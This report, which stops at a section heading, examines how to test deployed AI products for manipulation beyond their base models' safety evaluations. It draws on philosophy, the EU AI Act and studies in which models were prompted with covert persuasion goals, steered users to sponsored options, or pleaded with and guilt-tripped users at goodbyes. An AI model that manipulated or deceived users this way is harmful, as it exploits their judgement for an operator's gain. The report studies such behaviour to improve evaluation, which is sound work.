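# Assessing Deployed AI Products Beyond the Safety Evaluation of Their Base Models

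## Models, products and what a safety evaluation tests

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test AI models for safety, usually before release and sometimes after it. Almost everyone else uses models through products, such as a chat assistant on a phone, an app with a character that remembers the user's birthday, or a feed that picks the next video. A product contains at least one model, plus what the company running it adds: instructions, stored information about the user, filters, a screen design, rules for different kinds of account and a way of making money. Testing the product is a separate job from testing the model. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, observed that a large share of evaluation research has dealt with the model.

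### From model to product

A chat assistant is built on a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model, when given text, continues it in useful ways. The model produces this continuation piece by piece and keeps nothing from one request to the next. A reply can reflect the last ten messages or the user's name only if other software adds them to the text the model receives. Much of the software in a product exists to do this.

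The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT. GPT-5 processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A deployed product includes everything a user encounters, so it covers account rules, prices and advertising as well as the software.

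A product's operator is the company that builds and runs it. Some operators trained the model themselves, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Others pay to use a developer's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. A shop's customer service chatbot often works this way, and the shop may know little about how the developer trained the model.

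Researchers use the term "base model" in two senses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both in a single table. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large amount of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then post-train it on worked examples and with rewards for good outputs. Much of the model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, comes from post-training. Many papers use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained. The term can also mean the model that a developer provides for others to build on, which has normally been post-trained too. In this report, "base model" always means the finished model, including its safety training.

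### The path of one message

Suppose a woman on the free plan of a chat assistant says her flat is freezing and asks which heater to buy. In earlier conversations she mentioned that she rents and that money is tight. The details vary by product, and operators publish only some of them, but a message like hers typically goes through the steps below.

The operator's software looks up her account. Her account type (teenager or adult, free or paid, consumer or business) determines which features, limits and filters apply. Operators do not always trust the birthday a user gives. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the signals the company uses to predict whether a user is under 18: stated age, how long the account has existed, typical times of use, patterns of use over time and the general topics the person discusses.

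Next the software assembles the text for the model. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions, which users normally cannot see. It can set a name and a tone, rule out topics, or specify what to do when somebody mentions self-harm. Memory comes second and consists of stored information about the user that the product carries into later conversations. For the heater question, a search through her stored notes might show that she rents and is short of money. The current conversation follows, with her new message at the end. The model receives all of this as one long text, with markers that separate the operator's part from the user's.

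Many products can use more than one model, with routing software choosing among them. It may send a simple question to a small, cheap model and a harder one to a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The chosen model may also have tools, such as web search. To search, the model outputs a request, the operator's software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The advice about heaters may therefore rest partly on pages that heater shops wrote. Engineers call this use of looked-up documents "retrieval-augmented generation".

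The model now generates the reply, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how far it departs from the most likely one. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

One filter can check the user's message before it reaches the model, and another can check the model's draft reply. Both can block what they detect as harmful. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. After filtering, the interface presents the reply, perhaps with pictures of products, buttons for follow-up questions, or a character's face and voice.

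Because the woman is on a free plan, she may also see an advertisement. In ChatGPT, it usually appears below the response with a label. OpenAI's advertising system considers the context and intent of the conversation, the content of the ad and the advertiser's targeting choices, and ranks candidate ads by relevance and advertisers' bids. If she has left ad personalisation and memory on, past chats and stored memories can also influence the selection. OpenAI states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter its answers, and that the model does not see the ad unless the user shares it. Outsiders can check the ad's label and position, but so far they have only OpenAI's word that the ads are kept separate from the model.

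Some hours later, the product may send her a phone notification inviting her back. The model may have written it, but the operator sets the rules for when such messages go out.

| Step | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Operator | The plan and the stated age; seldom the operator's own estimate of age |
| System prompt | Operator | Usually nothing, though some operators publish theirs |
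| Memory | Operator, with some controls for the user | Often a list of saved notes; seldom which of them went into a given reply |
| Choice of model | Operator, sometimes the user | At most a model's name |
| Tools and retrieval | Operator; outside sites supply the content | Links, where the interface shows them |
| Generation | Developer through training, operator through settings | The reply; through an API, often a model of the same name |
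| Filters | Developer, operator or both | A refusal, often without its origin |
| Display | Operator | Everything, for that account on that day |
| Advertisement | Operator and advertisers | The ad and its label; not the rival bids |
| Notification | Operator | The message; not the rule that triggered it |

Researchers can work around some of these gaps, such as by opening several accounts with different ages and comparing the results, but they cannot read a hidden prompt or a routing rule this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how developers safeguard, evaluate and deploy their most advanced models is limited, and that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

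The path also varies between users of the same product. ChatGPT shows no ads to Plus subscribers or in Temporary Chats, which also don't use memory. When OpenAI began personalising ads, it left out users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The term "configuration" is therefore useful for one specific setting of all the parts at one date. If an operator rewrites the system prompt, the configuration changes even though the base model stays the same.

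### Companion apps, recommenders and how they earn money

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer an ongoing personal relationship with an AI character. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such apps have tens of millions of users. The steps are the same as in the heater question, but their relative importance differs. The system prompt describes a personality, memory holds the history of the relationship, and the app may send notifications in the character's name.

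A recommender selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or goods, for each user. Opening the app or scrolling down is enough to trigger it, so the user doesn't have to type anything. The software gathers candidate items, and a model predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each one. A ranking rule then combines these predictions with the operator's other aims, such as variety or the placement of paid items. The model need not be a language model, and the recommender produces an ordered list, so there may be no written response for an evaluator to grade.

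Three sources of revenue matter for these products: subscriptions, advertising and commission. Subscription revenue depends on how many users pay, how much they pay and how long they stay. Advertising revenue is the number of ads people see or click times the price advertisers pay for each, so it tends to rise with use. Commission is a share of the price when a user buys from a third party through the product, so it depends on completed sales. Advertising and commission both create what may be called a sponsor incentive, meaning that the operator gains when a user goes to a third party that pays it.

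Companion apps commonly offer a free basic version and sell a subscription, with extras such as voice calls or new outfits for the character. Some also carry ads. Revenue sources for recommenders vary by type of business. Social networks and free video sites get most of their revenue from advertising. Online marketplaces take commission from outside sellers and charge them for prominent positions, while film streaming services rely mainly on subscriptions.

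General assistants mix business models. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising as one pillar of the company's business, beside consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and API use. It reports that ChatGPT's advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch. By October 2026 the ads ran in 89 countries, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026), and OpenAI had begun to test business-sponsored agents with selected advertisers in the United States. Ads appear on both the free plan and Go, the cheaper paid plan. Users on the free plan can decline them in return for fewer daily messages, as OpenAI explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

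### How evaluators test a model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines safety evaluations in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as measurements of safety-relevant capabilities or behaviours "of a model or system", a definition that can include whole products. But according to *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), most evaluations send a model isolated prompts and leave out the interface and the setting in which people use it.

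*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the literature on evaluations by the property measured and the method used, among other dimensions. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as answer questions that would help somebody make a chemical weapon. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which evaluators can compare many models. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do across a range of situations. Standard targets include sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user), deception and bias. Capability and propensity can differ, since a model may be able to flatter but seldom do it.

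In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards by trying to get it to do what its developer has forbidden. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model and without it. Writers use these labels loosely. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, places red-teaming with uplift studies among "contextual" evaluations, which look beyond a model's outputs to their effects in the world. Kempermann and colleagues treat red-teaming as a technique for testing capabilities. A reader who sees "red-teaming" in a developer's safety document therefore has to look up what the testers did.

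Most of the practical guidance concerns automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance for these evaluations until 31 March 2026, under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

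In a typical safety evaluation, the evaluator chooses test items and writes a program that sends each one to the model through an API. Each item starts a new conversation, with no stored facts about a user. The evaluator sets the temperature and the amount of intermediate reasoning, and decides whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. The program asks each question several times because answers vary. A simple rule can score multiple-choice answers. Another language model usually scores open-ended answers against written criteria, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a sample of those scores with human judgements.

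*Safe for Whom?* contains a run of this kind. Kempermann and colleagues collected 1,452 posts about health and 1,248 about personal finance from Reddit, then used language models to pick out requests for advice and turn them into general questions. Two of the researchers chose the final set. The team put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a high temperature to get varied answers. Another OpenAI model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on pilot examples but did not check its scores against human experts on a large scale.

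The only steps in the heater example that a run like this includes are generation and any filtering that the developer applies to its API. The evaluator's prompt replaces the system prompt, the memory and the conversation so far. The run has no screen, advertisements or notifications. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that guidelines which rely on API access will miss parts of how deployed systems behave.

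Much of this is deliberate in a capability test. To find the most a model can do, evaluators adjust the prompts and settings until it performs well, a process called elicitation. The network's guidance recommends doing this on part of the question set, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and keeping the rest unseen for the final score so that the tuning does not inflate it. The same guidance recommends approximating real conditions when the aim is to learn how a model will serve customers. These two purposes require different test conditions, so readers need to know a test's purpose to interpret its score.

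NIST has also tried a broader design, testing whole applications in a pilot on everyday tasks such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot (NIST, 2025). Model testing used prepared prompts, such as asking who Monica's love interests are in *Friends*. Red-teamers had instructions to extract spoilers any way they could, or to make the application withhold harmless facts. Field testers tried to learn about a series they had not finished, wrote as many messages as they liked and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The field tests come closest to ordinary use, although the testers worked in NIST's own test environment and NIST accessed the applications through an API.

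## What makes a product manipulative

Evaluators who test a whole application, as NIST did in its pilot on television spoilers, need to know what they are looking for. Manipulation is harder to recognise than a spoiler because philosophers, computer scientists and legislators define it differently, so a product can pass under one definition and fail under another.

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. An assistant that tells the woman with the freezing flat what each heater costs to run informs her judgement, but it exploits that judgement if it plays on her fear of another cold night until she buys the most expensive one. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as exploiting.

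### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. One of the opening cases in *Online Manipulation* is journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager who sees such an advertisement can't see that it was shown to her because of her mood.

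A lot of manipulation happens openly. Robert Noggle gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

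Noggle's early account, from 1996, treats manipulation as trickery. In this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting belief, attention or emotion must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator need only think it is. The first version is easier to apply to software, since a program may have no view of what its user should feel. Both versions leave out nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without any false belief.

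The pressure account covers those cases. A manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that no reasonable person could refuse, since that would be coercion. A standard example is a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if the patient turns down a drug. Most defenders of this account claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers far more cases, but it doesn't explain why one word fits both. Noggle addressed this question in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). In his later work he argues that both induce mistakes, since trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. It isn't clear that all pressure works like that. Shlomo Cohen abandons a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none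 of them essential. Anne Barnhill, in more practical advice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, suggests naming the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Evaluators can do this without an agreed definition.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions of AI manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

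A system has an incentive to change its users when doing so can increase its reward. Suppose a recommender gets reward whenever a user watches a video. If it is trained to maximise total reward over months, it can gain by recommending videos today that make the user easier to please next month. If training counts only the next click, that incentive disappears, though the system still has an incentive to favour clickbait. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because training may never find a strategy that exploits it. The product's operator may also have an incentive to change users, since its revenue may depend on the same change.

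Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This condition is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. They make no claim about consciousness, and they hold designers responsible regardless.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to decide what they have to be unaware of, because someone may know that a feed ranks posts without knowing what it ranks them for. Surveys don't settle this, because people tend to answer yes when asked whether a system changed their behaviour.

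Carroll and colleagues discuss defining harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't work because people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Dropping harm from the definition of manipulation would also be a problem, because if all intentional influence counted, software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulative.

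### Persuasion, deception and other neighbours

Several related terms describe things that an assistant, app or feed could do to the woman shopping for a heater.

The assistant persuades a user if it argues openly that an oil-filled radiator suits her rented flat and she accepts the argument. Carroll and colleagues hold that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are persuaded, not manipulated. Persuasion need not be purely rational, though. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may add no information to a warning about smoking, but many people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

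A product deceives a user if it invents a shortage to hurry her. Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. True statements can also manipulate. In their example, someone who wants to keep a person off a plane mentions real, recent crashes.

An assistant would be sycophantic if it praised whichever heater a buyer already liked. This may come just from a trained habit of agreeing, and at its mildest it is only bad advice. It becomes manipulation when the assistant exploits the buyer's wish for approval to get a decision out of her.

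Dark patterns, also known as deceptive design, are interface tricks such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. Designers usually build them by hand to exploit known biases. Habit-forming design encourages repeated use, for example with daily streaks and reminders. A person who wants to practise Spanish every day may welcome a streak, so a habit-forming product isn't necessarily manipulative. Whether she would endorse the habit if asked, and whether she can drop it without a struggle, are better tests.

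### Can software manipulate without intentions?

One objection is that manipulation requires intentions, and software has none. If so, a product is manipulative only if someone at the company meant to manipulate users, and few companies would admit to that.

Manipulation may not require a conscious intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who argues that it is enough to aim to get people to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts work as an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend that.

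The same article describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out content, notifications and screen designs and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. Suppose a companion app tests twenty farewell messages on random groups of users and keeps the one that leaves the most people still chatting five minutes later. That message is a plea to stay. Nobody planned to make users feel guilty, but the operator chose the measure, ran the test and kept the message because of its effect on users.

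Carroll and colleagues review two definitions of intent that fit this process fairly well when applied to the operator. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require, roughly, that an agent performed the action, had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its goals better. The operator meets all these conditions. Ashton also requires the agent to foresee the result. An operator who looks only at the retention figures foresees longer sessions but perhaps not guilt, and Baron's notion of recklessness covers that case.

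A useful check is whether the operator's process would drop a begging message if begging stopped working. If it would, the message was there because of its effect on users. A single pleading reply that a model generates by chance would not meet this standard.

Evidence that an operator kept a design because it worked can replace evidence of intent, but an evaluator must still show that the influence bypasses or exploits judgement. Shops keep the window displays that sell best, and many of those simply show the goods clearly. Outsiders rarely see the records of an operator's experiments, so they can establish that a pattern is regular but often have to infer why it exists.

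### The legal test in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), which have applied since February 2025. An amendment published in July 2026 adds two further prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It rolled back nothing already in force, as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, confirms. The two clauses have these elements:

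| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability that stems from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially; people's ability to decide in an informed way suffers appreciably, and they take a decision they otherwise would not have taken | The aim or effect is to distort materially the behaviour of the vulnerable person or a member of the vulnerable group |
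| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that clause (a) applies only if every element is present and a plausible causal link connects the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The conduct element covers both providers, who bring a system to market, and deployers, who use it professionally, so each can be answerable for their part.

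The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The Commission reads the term as covering techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving. The ban also applies when people are aware of the attempt but cannot resist it, so the legal test covers more than hidden influence.

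A product can be manipulative even if no human intended it to be. The European Commission notes, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

The technique must be capable of causing a substantial distortion, even if it has not yet caused one. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. If the influence is highly personal, they can consider a particular individual instead.

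Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. Bruises or passing discomfort would normally not count as significant harm.

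Clause (b) requires no particular technique, and it doesn't mention informed decisions. On the other hand, it recognises only the listed sources of vulnerability.

Because fines for breaching Article 5 of the EU AI Act reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. About a year after the guidelines came out, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5. A product could also manipulate its users on every philosophical account and remain outside the ban because the likely harm is small. Compliance with Article 5 is therefore weak evidence that a product is not manipulative.

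### Hard cases

A companion app's character might say "I'll miss you" as the user signs off. Researchers have recorded emotional appeals at this moment in real apps. The user can see the message, so it counts as manipulative under the hidden-influence account only if that account covers hidden reasons for sending it, such as a rule that rewards longer sessions. It counts under the pressure account if it makes leaving feel unkind, and under the trickery account if the user feels guilty towards a character that will not be waiting. But the same words can be ordinary warmth in a story that the user enjoys. It helps to know whether such lines appear mostly at goodbyes, and whether the character lets the user go when she repeats that she is leaving. The Commission lists companion apps that foster emotional dependence among its examples of psychological harm, but one such farewell would hardly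 meet the threshold.

A user may ask for a needy character. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence, and audiences at a play agree to have their emotions worked on. But a user who chose a clingy character for an evening's fiction hasn't agreed to lose sleep over it or buy it presents. Her consent counts for more if she made the choice herself and can easily reverse it, and if the neediness stops when she says, outside the fiction, that she has had enough. According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions, a practice that meets all the elements of a ban is illegal even if the user consented. Her consent could still affect whether those elements are met, in particular whether her decision was informed.

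The definitions differ more sharply on a labelled advertisement shown at a moment of distress. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. A label reveals that the objective is to sell something, so the ad may well not count as manipulative on this definition. It can count as manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account, because the label doesn't explain why the ad appeared now. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list distress as a source of vulnerability. If the woman in the freezing flat says she is broke and then sees an ad for a ruinous loan, clause (b) could apply because of her economic situation. If she says she has just been through a break-up, a complaint would probably have to rely on clause (a).

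The hardest case is a feed that slowly changes what someone likes. There may be no specific message or moment to cite as evidence, and tastes also change without feeds. To say how much of the change the feed caused, an evaluator needs a baseline, such as a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or no feed at all. Formal models of preference change make these comparisons precise, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and the right choice is not obvious. Even a large shift would show only that the feed influenced people, which is not enough to call it manipulative. The case for calling it manipulative is much stronger if the ranking favours items because they change people in profitable ways, and if those people object once they learn of it.

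### Manipulation without a manipulative reply

In two of these cases, an evaluator could read every word on the screen and find nothing wrong. Products can influence people through timing, defaults and ordering, none of which is visible in a single reply.

Suppose two versions of a companion app each send ten messages a week reading "Thinking of you. Want to talk?" One sends them at random times, while the other sends them within minutes of the user writing that she feels lonely, because that is when she is most likely to buy a subscription. A grader who scores the messages one by one must give both versions the same mark, since the texts are identical. The grader can detect the difference only by comparing many messages with what the user was doing when each was sent.

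Defaults work because people tend to leave them unchanged. Registrations for organ donation rise greatly when people have to opt out instead of opting in. An operator can use the same tendency to keep personalised ads or late-night notifications switched on. The order of options can also be used to steer people. For example, an assistant might describe five heaters accurately but always put the two that pay commission at the top.

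Whether a list's order or a setting's default is manipulative depends on how the operator chose it and what it does to users. Operators can reply that a list needs some order and a setting needs some default, but this doesn't justify every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

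Personalisation makes manipulation harder to examine. Carroll and colleagues note, drawing on the legal literature, that an organisation tailoring messages to individuals at particular times may produce so many versions that it cannot monitor them all or recover them later. An assessment should therefore cover how a configuration behaves across many users over a period of use.

### Turning "non-manipulative" into claims that a test can settle

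No test can establish that a product is "non-manipulative" in general, because the word is open to dispute and the claim covers every user and situation. Barnhill's advice to name the specific feature suggests making a narrower claim that can be tested. Such a claim must specify a behaviour that two observers could recognise, a maximum rate or a comparison, and the users and situations it covers. It must also specify the product's configuration, because a new system prompt can invalidate an old result.

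*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models recommended a more expensive, sponsored flight over a cheaper one when the system prompt encouraged it. The study tested the models in a simulated booking service, not in finished products. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 per cent of the time when the simulated user seemed well off and 48.6 per cent when the user seemed disadvantaged, a gap that a single figure for all users would have hidden.

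The hard cases could become claims like those below. The thresholds are illustrative, and choosing them is a value judgement that testing can't settle.

| Product | Behaviour | Rate | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | After a clear goodbye, the character pleads, blames or hints at withheld news | Fewer than 1 in 100 goodbyes | Adults on the free plan with the default character |
| Companion app with a needy character | The neediness continues after a plain request to stop | Fewer than 1 in 100 requests | Users who chose that character |
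| Assistant with advertising | An ad for credit appears after the user mentions distress | No more often than in matched conversations without distress | Free-plan users aged 18 to 24 |
| Video feed | Users say they disapprove of how their tastes have changed | At most 2 percentage points above users of a chronological feed | New users after three months |

Some claims that a product is manipulative are about what it does, and others are about its effect on people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses shifts in belief as a measurable short-term effect of manipulation. A shift alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because good advice changes beliefs too. A claim about effects therefore needs a comparison with honest advice on the same question, or some measure of whether the new belief is better founded than the old one.

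The rate also determines how much testing a claim requires. If the true rate of pleading were 1 in 100, a tester would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 299 independent goodbyes. Fifty goodbyes without pleading are therefore too few to support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100". If the claim covers teenagers and adults separately, each group needs 299 goodbyes.

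## What a passed model evaluation shows about a product

A claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 of this app's replies is manipulative" is about a product, but most of the available test results are about models. It is tempting to reason that the model passed its safety tests, so the product built on it does not manipulate people. That conclusion follows only if six other things are true:

1. The tests measured manipulation.
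2. The model that answers users is the model that the evaluators tested.
3. The system prompt, memory, filters and other added layers leave the model's behaviour unchanged.
4. The product influences people only through its replies.
5. The test conversations resemble real ones.
6. Nothing relevant changes after the test.

People who draw the conclusion rarely state these premises. A bare chat window with a fixed model, no memory and a two-line system prompt may come close to meeting all six, but a companion app with notifications and a paid tier probably fails several. If even one premise is false, the model's result leaves open whether the product is manipulative.

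### What developers' manipulation tests measure

A model can pass tests on weapons, hacking and hate speech without being tested for manipulation. A pass is relevant only if at least one test counts manipulative behaviour or measures its effect on people, using a definition of manipulation that fits the claim about the product.

Some developers now run such tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons information, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers manipulation in an assessment of dual-use capabilities, which can serve good or bad ends. Such frameworks focus on severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold as capabilities that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe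 harm. A model far below that threshold could still plead with lonely users at bedtime.

Google DeepMind has also published its method. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a view, on a scale of 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Everyone gave their view again and got chances to act on it, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.)

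In both chat groups, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. One group's prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other's left these out and included instructions not to deceive people or make things up. Another language model searched the replies in the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies with the instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent without them.

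The evaluation therefore tested Gemini 3 Pro in a text chat on a research platform, with a covert goal in its system prompt and paid participants as users. This setup differs considerably from the Gemini app. No group talked to a version of the model without a covert goal, so 8.8 per cent isn't an estimate for an ordinary assistant, which might manipulate much less. It is also weak evidence about companion apps, and Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance as contexts that may need testing.

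Their results also make it harder to define a pass. In the policy experiments, one chat group received far more manipulative replies than the other, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less movement towards the model's position. These correlations are exploratory and don't show that appeals to guilt backfire. They do show that counting manipulative techniques and measuring changed minds are separate tests, and that a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

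The model's effect also varied by subject and location. Compared with the cards, it was largest in finance and smallest in health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An operator planning a health app for India would learn little from a good result on investment advice in the UK.

### Whether users get the tested model

Even a well-designed test covers only one set of weights. Developers identify a fixed version, or snapshot, by a label such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", whereas "GPT-5" names a product line. To apply a published result to a product, an outsider needs a chain of custody, a record linking the evaluated snapshot to the one the product uses.

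*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six companies that host models for others). None met the full standard for a chain of custody, which is to consistently name the evaluated version, give an identifier for the served version, and explain which changes lead to a new evaluation. The researchers also ran four small probes, which showed that behaviour could vary with the serving endpoint, the language and the date. They could not trace these differences to a cause, because no public information linked the served system to a tested one.

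*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers and seven hosts and found much the same. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names an exact snapshot that it tested, and some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest values across several internal versions. No developer lets an outsider trace an API reply back to the evaluation of the model that produced it. None of the seven developers that also run a consumer chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

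GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it at length. Its system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, but the card doesn't identify which produced the scores. An auditor with API access therefore cannot tell whether she is querying the evaluated model.

Better records are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a string computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. An evaluator who records the hash can check later whether the host is still serving the same deployment. Contracts also hinder outside checks. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they might cover benchmarking.

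One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, although a co-author audited the evidence. The scores reflect what companies disclose, so they don't show that any company tests one model and quietly serves another. An operator may have internal records that prove it serves the model it tested, and it could show them to an auditor. Someone who has only the published documents has to take this on trust.

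### Added layers and other channels

An evaluator who tests the model with all the added layers in place does not need to assume that they leave its behaviour unchanged. Without such a test, there is little reason to make that assumption unless the layers are trivial. When Akbulut and colleagues changed only the system prompt, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent.

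Layers added to a model can also improve its behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. A filter against guilt-tripping could make a companion app gentler than its model was in tests. Finding out whether the layers improve or worsen behaviour requires testing each product. Abraham and Bucknall point out that an app and an API can differ in version, prompt and filters without public notice.

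The assumption that a product affects users only through its replies is nearly true for a plain text chat. It is false for a product that also influences them through timing, defaults or ordering, such as a companion app that sends "Thinking of you" just after a user writes that she is lonely. A language model's test results have no bearing on how a video feed ranks its items.

### 3,000 clean replies and the missing goodbyes

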